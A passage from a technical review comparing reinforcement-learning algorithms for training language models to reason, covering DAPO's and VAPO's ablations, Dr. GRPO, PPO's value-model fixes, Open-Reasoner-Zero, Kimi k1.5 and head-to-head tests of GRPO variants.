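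Even much larger gains have failed to hold up elsewhere. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-evaluated several projects that had applied reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. One of them, OpenRS, had reported gains of 10–15% on AIME and two other benchmarks, but the re-evaluation found no statistically significant improvement. DAPO's full gain of twenty points is much too large to doubt on these grounds, but the one point for the token-level loss is small enough to doubt.

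### Asymmetric clipping

Asymmetric clipping addresses entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In the team's first runs with PPO and GRPO, entropy fell quickly, and the answers to some questions became nearly identical. A group of nearly identical answers usually receives identical rewards, which give the model little to learn from.

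They trace the collapse to PPO's upper clipping limit. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a token's gradient stops once its probability has grown by a fifth. A token at probability 0.9 cannot reach this limit, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Likely tokens can therefore become near-certain while the probability of rare ones, such as the first word of an unusual approach, barely rises. Their measurements fit this account, since the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

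DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. The rare token's probability can now rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 in one round, and these increases compound because the ratio returns to 1 each time the policy samples new answers. If every round pushed the token exactly to its limit, it would need 16 rounds to climb from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with 22 under the old limit. The faster climb could matter because if the policy becomes near-deterministic first, the rare token stops appearing in the samples and is no longer reinforced. The team's curves show higher entropy with the new limit.

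DeepSeek went much further in the same direction, setting $\varepsilon$ to 10 for R1's first reinforcement learning stage. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the clip ratio "plays a crucial role in training". Its contributions list credits Zhibin Gou with proposing a large clipping range to improve GRPO, and Gou, Zhihong Shao and Junxiao Song with demonstrating its significance. If the limit applies to single tokens and not to whole answers, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.11 in one round. Clipping is then almost inactive, so the refinement that DeepSeek considered crucial consists largely of switching off a part of PPO.

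This setting also conflicts with part of DAPO's reasoning. The *DAPO* team kept the lower limit at 0.8 because they expected a looser one to let training push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero, reducing the variety of answers. Setting $\varepsilon = 10$ effectively removes the lower limit, yet R1 still trained successfully. However, R1's first stage started from a model already fine-tuned on example reasoning, and the two teams used different base models, so both could be right about their own runs.

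If DeepSeek used a similarly wide clipping range on Qwen2.5-32B, that setting may be the missing detail that explains part of the gap between its 47% and the 30% that plain GRPO reached with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Later methods, including CISPO and GSPO, replace PPO's token-by-token clipping with other schemes.

### Dynamic sampling

Groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong contribute nothing to a GRPO update, and *DAPO* reports that the share of all-correct groups kept growing during training. As that share grows, fewer of the 512 questions in a batch contribute to the gradient, which gets noisier. Dynamic sampling discards these groups and keeps drawing questions until the batch is filled with groups that have both correct and wrong answers.

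If half of all groups are unanimous, the system has to sample answers to about 1,024 questions to fill a batch of 512. The discarded groups would have added zero to the gradient, so the average gradient points in nearly the same direction as before. But twice as many useful groups contribute to it, which halves its variance. Dynamic sampling therefore has much the same effect as a larger batch that grows automatically as the questions get easier for the model.

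That would normally mean dynamic sampling only makes training more efficient, in exchange for generating extra answers. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cautions about the computation this takes. *DAPO* argues that a few more short answers add little time in a system where every processor waits for the longest ones, and that its run reached the same accuracy sooner because it needed fewer steps. The increase from 42% to 50% suggests that dynamic sampling also raises the highest accuracy training can reach, but the table doesn't show whether the run without it would have caught up with more training. *DAPO* also claims to have passed DeepSeek's result in half as many steps, but this doesn't mean it used half as much computation, since each of its steps may use more answers.

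Keeping only mixed groups also biases the baseline. If a policy solves a question 5% of the time and samples eight answers, the mean reward in mixed groups averages 0.149, about three times the true rate. Right answers to hard questions therefore get too little credit. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it. Plain GRPO has the same bias, because its unanimous groups have no effect either.

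### Long and overlong answers

Because GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, a token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer. *DAPO* reports that the policy therefore learned too little from good long answers and was penalized too little for bad ones, which were often full of gibberish and repetition. It also reports an unhealthy rise in entropy and answer length.

Their token-level loss sums the terms for all tokens in the group and divides once by the total number of tokens, so every token has the same weight, whatever the length of its answer. This restores the sum over tokens in the ordinary policy gradient, up to a factor that all answers in the group share. The team acknowledge that the gain in accuracy was small and say they value the change mainly because it makes training more stable and answer length grow more steadily.

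The two remaining rows of the table deal with answers that reach the length limit. These answers are cut off before their conclusion and penalized by default, so sound reasoning that runs too long is penalized like a mistake. Overlong filtering leaves these answers out of the update, which raised accuracy from 30% to 36%. Soft overlong punishment starts penalizing answers before they reach the limit. There is no penalty up to 16,384 tokens, and from there it rises linearly to 1 at 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5 instead of 1.

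Both changes would work equally well with REINFORCE or PPO, since they alter the reward or the data, not the gradient formula. A higher length limit would also make truncated answers rarer, and R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit.

### Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued for removing two divisions from GRPO. Dividing by each answer's length reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives more weight to very easy and very hard questions. With a single update per batch, their version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), is the same as RLOO apart from a constant factor.

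Liu and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, which they trained on MATH questions and evaluated on five mathematics benchmarks. Answers kept getting longer under plain GRPO even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO their length levelled off, and wrong answers in particular became much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. They saw the same difference in length on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining. They claim that Dr. GRPO saves computation by using fewer tokens, not that GRPO fails without the change.

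They also trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight A100 processors. With the prompt template they used, its AIME 2024 score rose from 16.7% to 43.3%. This shows how little compute such training can need with a suitable base model, but it doesn't isolate the algorithm's contribution.

Liu and colleagues' stronger claim is that some of the growth in R1-Zero's answers, which many readers took as a sign of emerging reasoning, may be an artefact of the length term. The evidence is good for their own small models, but the argument is weaker for R1-Zero because the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* has no division by answer length. If DeepSeek's code followed that formula, R1-Zero's answers grew for some other reason.

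Liu and colleagues also found this bias in PPO code. All five open-source implementations they examined divide by length, although PPO's formula does not, and this mismatch predates GRPO. They guess that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. Some published comparisons of PPO and GRPO may therefore have compared two implementations with the same flaw.

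Removing a divisor also changes the size of the loss, which complicates any before-and-after test. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), dropping the standard deviation can shrink the advantage by nearly a factor of 3 in groups of eight and by a factor of up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. Dropping the length can enlarge the loss by a factor of 1,000 to 30,000. Dividing by a fixed constant, as Liu and colleagues do, keeps the scale manageable. The usual optimizers also adjust for the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor mostly cancels.

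### Dropping the KL penalty

These papers provide little evidence for removing the KL penalty. The argument for removing it is that an exact checker leaves little of the over-optimization that the penalty guards against, and that a policy learning to reason at length has to move far from the base model. The *DAPO* team dropped the penalty for this reason, but their ablation doesn't measure the effect of dropping it. Liu and colleagues set it to zero throughout, which also saves the memory and computation needed for the reference model. They cite Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained without the penalty, as a sign that removing it may also improve performance.

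DeepSeek kept the penalty but weakened it in two ways. Its coefficient was only 0.001, and every 400 steps the team replaced the reference model with the latest policy. Over R1-Zero's 10,400 steps, the reference changed about 26 times. The penalty discouraged the policy from moving quickly away from a recent version of itself, but did not keep it near the base model. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the replacement as a way to balance exploration and stability. R1-Zero is therefore no evidence that using the base model as a fixed reference helps, and it doesn't show that a run can do without any penalty. Some later large runs have brought KL penalties back.

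### Repairs to PPO's value model

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a few dozen examples of the required format, then trained it using PPO with the usual settings. The model's answers abruptly got shorter, its accuracy fell as soon as PPO training began, and it scored 5.6% on AIME at the end of the run.

They found two causes, both in the value model. One was how it was initialized. Developers who train with human feedback usually initialize the value model from the reward model, which is trained to score only finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The value model's predictions therefore rise as an answer proceeds, whatever the quality of the reasoning. GAE credits each rise to the tokens just before it, so early tokens get undeserved credit and the policy drifts towards short answers. The remedy,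 value pretraining, holds the policy fixed for a while and trains the value model to predict the rewards that the policy's answers receive.

The other cause was $\lambda$, which standard implementations use to compute both the policy's advantages and the value model's training targets. When $\lambda$ is 0.95, the final reward has almost no effect on the target for a token thousands of places earlier, so the value model learns mostly from its own later predictions. Yuan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 for the value model and kept it lower for the policy. They call this change decoupled GAE and the repaired algorithm VC-PPO.

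With a context of about 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 41.9%, against 35.8% for GRPO. With 16,000 tokens the figures were 48.8% and 38.9%. (Their headline improvement, from 5.6 to 49.0, appears to set a short-context baseline beside a long-context result.)

A separate test varied the policy's $\lambda$ while keeping the value model's at 1. Accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. This bears on whether noise is a practical problem for pretrained models. Ahmadian and colleagues had found $\lambda = 1$ best for short answers. In this test, which used long answers and a better value model, lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 made the advantage estimates less accurate but also less noisy, and the score rose by 12.5 points. Even with $\lambda = 1$ everywhere, PPO with a pretrained value model reached 29.4%, more than five times the score of the collapsed run. Most of the improvement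 over that run therefore required only pretraining the value model and setting $\lambda$ to 1, which GAE had always allowed.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), many from the same ByteDance group, combined these repairs in *VAPO* with two of DAPO's changes and three others. The first adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the answer's length $l$, using $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.05\, l)$. That gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000, so the advantage's look-ahead is always roughly 5% of the answer's length. The second adds a small imitation term that makes correct answers more probable, which amounts to a fixed bonus on their advantages. The third samples 16 answers to each of 512 questions instead of one answer to each of 8,192.

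The full VAPO method scored 60% on AIME 2024. Unlike the DAPO table, VAPO's ablation removes one part at a time from the full method.

| Part removed from VAPO | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | |
| Value pretraining | 11 | 49 |
| Decoupled GAE | 33 | 27 |
| Length-adaptive $\lambda$ | 45 | 15 |
| Asymmetric clipping | 46 | 14 |
| Token-level loss | 53 | 7 |
| Imitation term | 54 | 6 |
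| Several answers per question | 55 | 5 |
| All seven (plain PPO) | 5 | 55 |

The losses from removing VAPO's seven modifications one at a time add up to 123 points, but removing all seven together lowers the score by only 55. The modifications depend on one another, so no single number measures what one contributes. Asymmetric clipping added 2 points when the *DAPO* team introduced it second, while removing it from VAPO lowers the score by 14. The token-level loss added 1 point in *DAPO*, and removing it from VAPO lowers the score by 7. These larger drops support the argument that *DAPO*'s table understates both modifications. The counterargument is that the VAPO team tuned the other parts with these two present, so removing either one leaves an untuned system.

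*VAPO* reports three runs of the full method, which is better practice than in most of this work. Their peak scores were all between 60 and 61, and this close agreement makes the larger losses in the table credible.

The baselines deserve more suspicion than the winning runs. Plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B scored 30% in *DAPO*, and 35.8% and 38.9% in experiments by Yuan and colleagues, whose author list overlaps with *DAPO*'s. The 38.9% run had a shorter length limit than DAPO's. The training questions and initial fine-tuning also differed, and the resulting spread of nearly nine points is larger than the gain from any single step in DAPO's ablation. DeepSeek's 47% is no better as a baseline because, as Yuan and colleagues point out, its training data is not public, so a higher score may reflect better questions.

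### Additions and removals

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes each GRPO variant as GRPO with one or two terms changed. Many of the changes are deletions. Dr. GRPO removes two divisors, and DAPO's token-level loss removes one of the same two. Dropping the KL penalty removes a term and the reference model. DeepSeek's wide clipping range comes close to removing the clip, and DAPO's asymmetric version loosens it. Applied together, with one update per batch, these changes reduce GRPO to REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline. None of the deletions can be an invention that reasoning training needed, because a team that had started from REINFORCE would never have had the deleted parts.

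Dynamic sampling is harder to classify as a removal or an addition. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats it mathematically as a removal too, because it drops the groups that carry no signal. In practice it adds a loop to the sampling software, and it produced the largest single gain in DAPO's table. The overlong penalty is also an addition, as are VAPO's imitation term and all the work on the value model. The additions to GRPO are easy to program and require no new theory. They raised the score of a method that already worked, since plain GRPO had climbed from near 0% to 30% without them.

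The only outright training failure in these experiments came from PPO's value model. A team that had tried long reasoning with PPO before 2024, with $\lambda$ at 0.95 and a value model copied from a reward model, could well have seen its model's answers get shorter and concluded that the idea was hopeless. It could have avoided this by setting $\lambda$ to 1 and training the value model first, or by replacing the value model with the average reward over several answers.

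## Reasoning runs that worked with PPO or other algorithms

Yuan and colleagues used λ = 0.95 in the PPO run that collapsed. In February 2025 a team from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University released a reasoning model trained with PPO at λ = 1, and it scored about as well as DeepSeek's run on the same base model. Other teams improved their models with PPO and verifiable rewards, or with a method without a value model or clipping. Some finished their experiments before DeepSeek published R1.

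### Open-Reasoner-Zero

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5-32B with what they call "vanilla PPO". They did so without first training it to imitate example solutions, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero. The model sampled several answers to each question, and an answer earned 1 if the text between two answer tags matched the reference and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek had also rewarded the correct format, but Hu and colleagues found that the base model learned the format quickly without such a reward. They set the clipping constant to the usual 0.2 and used no KL penalty. Their 57,000 training questions covered mathematics and computer-generated reasoning puzzles. They left out proofs, which a simple program cannot check, and questions that were far too easy or far too hard.

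They set both λ and the discount factor γ to 1. The discount factor shrinks a reward according to how many tokens away it is. With γ = 0.999, a reward 1,000 tokens away keeps 37% of its value and one 5,000 tokens away keeps 0.7%, so a policy can get more reward by finishing early. Setting γ to 1 removes this discount. Together, the two settings reduce the advantage to $R - V_t$, the final reward minus the value model's prediction.

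| Model, all trained from Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 48.1 | 36.0 | 92.2 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | 47.0 | not reported | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| DAPO, re-evaluated by Hu and colleagues | 48.3 | 37.9 | 71.8 | 16.0 |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four options each. Hu and colleagues call their results superior to DeepSeek's, but the margins are only 1.1, 0.6 and 0.5 points. They averaged 16 answers per question, which leaves a standard error of up to 2.3 points on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, so the two models are better described as tied. DAPO scored 16% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing. Its training questions all had integer answers, which suggests that the low score reflects a problem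 with answer format, and it would be wrong to credit PPO with the gap.

A tie is still a strong result for PPO, because both runs started from the same base model, the comparison covers three benchmarks, and the recipe is fully public. But it does not show that the two algorithms are equally good. The two runs used different training questions, and better questions could have made up for a worse algorithm in either run.

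### The claim about training steps

Hu and colleagues also say they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, roughly 1,000 against 10,000. Steps are a poor unit for this comparison because their size varies between systems. R1-Zero's run used 5.3 million answers. In a side experiment, Hu and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers in each round. If their main run had used rounds of that size, 1,000 rounds would have used 8.2 million answers. The claim is therefore not good evidence that PPO learned from less data or used less computation.

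### Longer answers without GRPO

Hu and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and answer length grew along with reward in all of them. In the 32-billion-parameter run, answers grew to several thousand tokens, and reward kept rising even though their length fluctuated widely. An earlier version of the paper describes "step moments" in the 7-billion-parameter run, when accuracy and answer length on the test questions both jumped.

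They also searched the answers for five words or phrases associated with reflection, such as "wait" and "recheck". Correct answers containing one of them were longer than the average answer throughout training. This is weak evidence that reflection caused the success, since a longer answer has more chances to contain "however". The growth in length itself matters more here. Liu and colleagues had suggested that GRPO's division by answer length might explain part of the growth in R1-Zero's answers. Neither GRPO's advantage nor its objective appears in Open-Reasoner-Zero, and answers grew anyway. (Liu and colleagues did find the same division in several open-source PPO programs, so this does not fully rule out their explanation.)

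Final scores depended heavily on model size. With the same method, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 1.0% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 3.5% at 1.5 billion, 17.9% at 7 billion and 48.1% at 32 billion. By comparison, all of DAPO's modifications together had added 20 points.

StepFun's *Open-Reasoner-Zero* page reports that the recipe also improved a model that had already learned to reason at length, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Its accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.2% on AIME 2024 and from 49.1% to 60.0% on AIME 2025. PPO therefore still produced gains well above the accuracy at which the 32-billion-parameter run had stopped.

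### Which settings mattered

Hu and colleagues compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.95 over 200 steps. The training reward rose quickly and kept growing with λ = 1. With λ = 0.95 it rose much more slowly and answer length collapsed, even though answers in this test were only about a thousand tokens long. DeepSeek also found that λ made a large difference in its own test of PPO.

Yuan and colleagues found that a λ of 0.99 for the policy beat a λ of 1 by 12.5 points, but they kept the value model's λ at 1 throughout that test. The usual PPO implementation lowers both together. Their finding and Hu and colleagues' result can both be right if a low λ does harm mainly through the value model. Hu and colleagues did not test values between 0.95 and 1, so their experiment supports only the claim that λ = 1 is better than the common default.

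They also measured the effect of the KL penalty, which *DAPO* had dropped without a test. On the 7-billion-parameter model, both PPO's form of the penalty and GRPO's slowed the growth of reward and answer length compared with no penalty. In another side experiment, one update per round of sampling gave higher rewards and longer answers than several updates did. With a single update, PPO at these settings is REINFORCE with a learned baseline.

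More data helped too. When training used 7,500 questions from MATH, both reward and response length leveled off early, while the full set of 57,000 kept producing gains. A team that tried the same algorithm only on the smaller set might have concluded that the algorithm was limiting the results.

### The case for PPO over GRPO

Hu and colleagues chose PPO partly because they think its value model makes training more stable by detecting bad patterns, especially text that repeats in a loop. GRPO gives every token of a correct answer the same positive advantage, including any in a loop, and they think this can reinforce looping until training collapses. In their measurements, the value model assigned lower values to repetitive text than to coherent text, and PPO's advantages on repetitive tokens were more negative than GRPO's.

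The formula $R - V_t$ makes their explanation harder to accept. Suppose the policy solves a question half the time, but only one time in twenty once it has entered a loop. An accurate value model predicts 0.5 before the loop and 0.05 inside it. If the answer fails, the token that starts the loop gets an advantage of −0.5, and later tokens in the loop get −0.05. If the answer succeeds despite the loop, those later tokens get +0.95. The advantage of the later tokens averages zero over successes and failures, because the value model's prediction already matches the success rate inside the loop. In this example, GRPO gives every token −1 if the answer fails and +1 if it succeeds, so the tokens inside the loop average −0.9.

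An accurate value model therefore penalizes entering the loop, which is useful, but it does not penalize the rest of the loop more than GRPO does. The pattern that Hu and colleagues measured must have another cause, such as errors in the predictions or a difference in how the two sets of advantages were scaled. They support the claim that GRPO eventually collapses with an online discussion among people trying to reproduce R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO for 10,400 steps, so collapse is at least avoidable.

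### Small replications in January 2025

SimpleRL-Reason, which Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) published on 25 January, used PPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematical training. They sampled eight answers to each of 8,000 MATH questions and used fixed rules to reward them. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.2% to 48.8%. Fine-tuning the same base model on worked solutions to the same questions lowered the average to 26.5%, so seeing more mathematics does not by itself explain the gain. The AIME 2024 score doubled from 16.7% to 33.3%, but that is a difference of five questions. The rise on MATH500, from 52.4% to 77.2%, is much more reliable because that benchmark has 500 questions.

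Answers at first became shorter, because training discouraged the base model's tendency to write both prose and code. They then grew longer and began to include self-correction. Zeng and colleagues say they completed many of the experiments before R1 came out and arrived independently at much the same approach. They describe their use of PPO as the main difference from DeepSeek's method but do not claim it was better.

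In *TinyZero*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on two much easier tasks, multiplication and countdown. In countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. According to the project page, a 3-billion-parameter base model learned to search through possibilities and check its own attempts, and readers could reproduce this for less than $30. Trying combinations and checking the result is the natural way to solve countdown, so success there is little evidence of how the training would work on competition mathematics. But at that price, even a student with a suitable base model could have found the first signs of the effect.

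### Tülu 3, two months before R1

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, combined PPO with verifiable rewards before R1 appeared. It released its Tülu 3 models on 22 November 2024, according to its *Welcome to Open Instruct*. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the last stage of training. The team started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and trained them first on example answers, then on human-style preferences between answers. The final stage used questions from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, along with instructions where a program could check whether the model had followed them. The reward was 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the team kept a KL penalty.

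The gains were modest. For the largest model (405 billion parameters), the last stage raised accuracy on MATH from 59.9% to 67.3%, but part of this rise made up for a drop from 63.4% during the preceding preference training. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 94.2% to 95.5%, and the average over all benchmarks except safety rose by one point.

Tülu 3 was not a reasoning model of the kind that followed, but PPO was probably not what held it back. The first published use of GRPO gained five points on MATH and did not produce a reasoning model either. Both algorithms gave modest gains in 2024 and large gains in early 2025, so much of the change must have come from other things, such as the base model, the difficulty of the questions, the permitted answer length and the duration of training.

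Ai2 later switched from PPO to GRPO for Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model released on 12 February 2025. Ai2 says the model outperformed its predecessor in almost all evaluations. According to its model card, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3.1-8B*, only the reinforcement learning stage differed, but Ai2 also tuned that stage's training settings further. No PPO run received the same extra tuning, so the improvement could have come from either the new algorithm or the tuning.

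### Kimi k1.5

*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) described a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI on 22 January 2025, within days of R1's release. The model's reported accuracy was 77.5% on AIME 2024, close to R1-Zero's 77.9%, and 96.2% on MATH500. Its starting point differed from R1-Zero's because the team first fine-tuned it on examples of long reasoning.

Their algorithm begins from a different objective. In each round, training tries to raise the expected reward while keeping the new policy close to $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that sampled the round's answers. A constant $\tau$ sets the strength of the restraint:

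$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r(q,o) \right] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left( \pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}} \right).$$

This problem has an exact solution for each question. The best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the old probability of each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$, then divides by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives an equation that holds for every answer:

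$$r(q,o) - \tau \log Z = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(o \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o \mid q)}.$$

Training can therefore put the current policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and minimize the squared difference between the two sides. The remaining obstacle is $Z$, a sum over all possible answers. The team replaced $\tau \log Z$ with $\bar r$, the mean reward of the $k$ answers sampled for the question, which is a good approximation when $\tau$ is large. Up to a constant factor, each update then follows

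$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left[ (r_j - \bar r)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_j \mid q) \;-\; \frac{\tau}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o_j \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_j \mid q)} \right)^{2} \right].$$

The left-hand term is REINFORCE with the group's mean reward as its baseline. The right-hand term pulls an answer's probability back towards its value at the time of sampling. On the first update, the current policy is still the one that sampled the answers, so this term is zero and only REINFORCE remains. On later updates, it limits how far the policy moves, as clipping does in PPO and GRPO. The formula doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards or by the length of the answer.

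Kimi k1.5 thus shares only the group mean with GRPO's advantage formula, and RLOO uses nearly the same baseline. The Kimi Team left out the value model partly for efficiency and partly because they suspected it would discourage useful mistakes. Suppose the policy can either take a correct next step or make an error that it later corrects. An accurate value model would predict a lower reward after the error, so training would penalize the error, even though the policy needs to practise correcting its mistakes.

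This objection applies mainly to a low λ, where the advantage depends on how the value model's prediction changes over the next few tokens. With λ = 1, if the answer ends up correct, both the mistaken step and its correction get a positive advantage. So Open-Reasoner-Zero's value model did not prevent its answers from growing longer and more reflective.

### How far these runs settle the question

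Reasoning training did not need GRPO. Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO to reach DeepSeek's scores from the same base model, and Kimi k1.5 came close to R1-Zero's AIME score with an update that is nearly plain REINFORCE.

The runs provide much less evidence about whether PPO is an efficient use of compute. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that researchers have largely abandoned PPO's value model because it requires too much compute and is inaccurate. Open-Reasoner-Zero shows that training with a value model was feasible at 32 billion parameters, but it doesn't show whether the benefit justified the extra compute.

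They also leave open whether training needs several answers to each question, since Open-Reasoner-Zero, SimpleRL-Reason and Kimi k1.5 all sampled several. Lambert, in the Interconnects newsletter post *Recent reasoning research*, praised GRPO chiefly for sampling several answers, because training from human feedback had commonly used one answer per prompt in each batch. The only test so far is in *VAPO*, where PPO's score fell from 60 to 55 points with one answer per question.

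Timing also limits the evidence. Hu and colleagues released their first account on 18 February 2025, about four weeks after R1. Knowing that a method can succeed makes it reasonable to keep adjusting settings after a failed run, and a team without that knowledge might have given up. SimpleRL-Reason's early experiments and Kimi k1.5 did not depend on R1's publication, but both came after o1. The timing therefore leaves open whether anyone would have found the right settings without that knowledge, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that PPO could do the job, because hindsight cannot make a defective algorithm work.

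The choice of base model is a more serious limitation. *SimpleRL-Zoo* warns that most replications used Qwen2.5 models, which may be unrepresentative because they show self-reflection before any reinforcement learning. Such models can improve with very little training data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a single training question raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500. An algorithm that works on such a responsive model might fail on another. The later conference version of *Open-Reasoner-Zero* reports that the recipe also worked on other model families without changes to the algorithm, which Hu and colleagues present as evidence that it generalizes. Their earlier tests included a Llama 3.1 model, but it had already been fine-tuned on long reasoning. Kimi k1.5 eases the concern somewhat because it was Moonshot's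 own model.

"Vanilla PPO" is also a slightly misleading name for what Hu and colleagues ran. Developers training on human feedback had typically used PPO with λ = 0.95 and a KL penalty, both of which made training worse in Hu and colleagues' tests. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about images, still uses both settings in its PPO baseline, with the KL penalty included in the token rewards. Changing these settings doesn't require a new algorithm, but developers need to know which settings suit long answers.

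## Direct comparisons of algorithms on the same model and data

Open-Reasoner-Zero and DeepSeek's run started from the same base model but used different training questions, so their tie doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. Several teams, including DeepSeek, have run direct comparisons that keep the model and questions fixed and change only the algorithm.

### DeepSeek's test of its own algorithm

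A supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO with GRPO on MATH questions, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active for each token. With λ = 0.95, which DeepSeek describes as the default in most open-source PPO software, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. With λ = 1, PPO improved substantially and came close to GRPO. DeepSeek reports these results as training curves and verbal descriptions, so the remaining gap is hard to state exactly.

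DeepSeek states that a well-tuned PPO performs comparably to its own algorithm. This is more credible because DeepSeek had an incentive to present its algorithm as better. PPO would have worked on this model with one setting changed.

The same test shows how easily a team could have missed this. Standard PPO software reports no error at λ = 0.95, so a team that got poor results could reasonably have blamed the base model or the idea itself. DeepSeek's test cannot show how much this affected when reasoning models appeared, because that depends on how many teams tried and how persistently they searched.

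DeepSeek concluded that GRPO is more practical because PPO needs extra runs to tune λ and extra memory for the value model. The point about memory is sound, but the one about tuning is weaker, because a team can try several values of λ on a small model, as DeepSeek did here, with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a model with 671 billion parameters. The best value may shift with answer length, so some further tuning may still be needed. GRPO needs tuning too, since DeepSeek considered its clipping range crucial.

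### GRPO without the importance ratio and clipping

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues removed parts of GRPO and measured the effects in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (2026). Their main variant drops the importance ratio and the clipping, leaving REINFORCE with GRPO's group advantages. It keeps the division by the standard deviation and by answer length, as well as the KL penalty.

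They also tested three more drastic simplifications. "Positive-only" GRPO sets every negative advantage to zero, so the model learns only from answers that scored above average. RAFT, an older method, picks the best answer in each group and fine-tunes the model to imitate it. The third is REINFORCE on raw rewards, with no baseline.

The table gives average accuracy on five English-language mathematics benchmarks.

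| Training method | Qwen2.5-0.5B (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Llama 3.2 1B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| GRPO without ratio and clipping | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| Positive-only GRPO | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| RAFT | 8.7 | 36.0 | 19.0 |
| REINFORCE on raw rewards | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |

(The paper prints 13.4 as the average for the untrained Llama model, but the five scores beside it average 17.2.)

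Removing the ratio and clipping did no harm on any of the three models. Carrino and colleagues suggest that the stripped-down version may be better, because it beat GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons across nine benchmarks and three models, with one tie. But if the two methods were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the stripped-down version would occur by chance about one time in twelve, even if the comparisons were independent. Its one-point lead on the 1.5-billion-parameter model is also small, since one question in AMC23, the smallest benchmark, is worth 2.5 points on that benchmark and half a point in the average. It is safer to conclude that the two versions performed equally well, as expected from the algebra when each batch receives only one or a few updates.

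The baseline mattered much more, at least on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where REINFORCE on raw rewards became unstable. It ended below the untrained model and 7.4 points below the version with group advantages. On the other two models, this method improved performance, but by less than GRPO did.

Williams's 1992 version of REINFORCE already included a baseline, so this failure doesn't show that REINFORCE was inadequate before GRPO. It also doesn't show precisely what the baseline contributes, because subtracting the group mean both makes the gradient less noisy and gives below-average answers negative advantages. Each correct answer earned 1 point, and an answer in the requested format earned another 0.1. Without a baseline, training therefore slightly reinforces wrong answers in the right format and never penalizes any answer. Positive-only GRPO and RAFT also lack negative advantages,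 and on the smallest model, their rewards and answer lengths collapsed within 20 steps.

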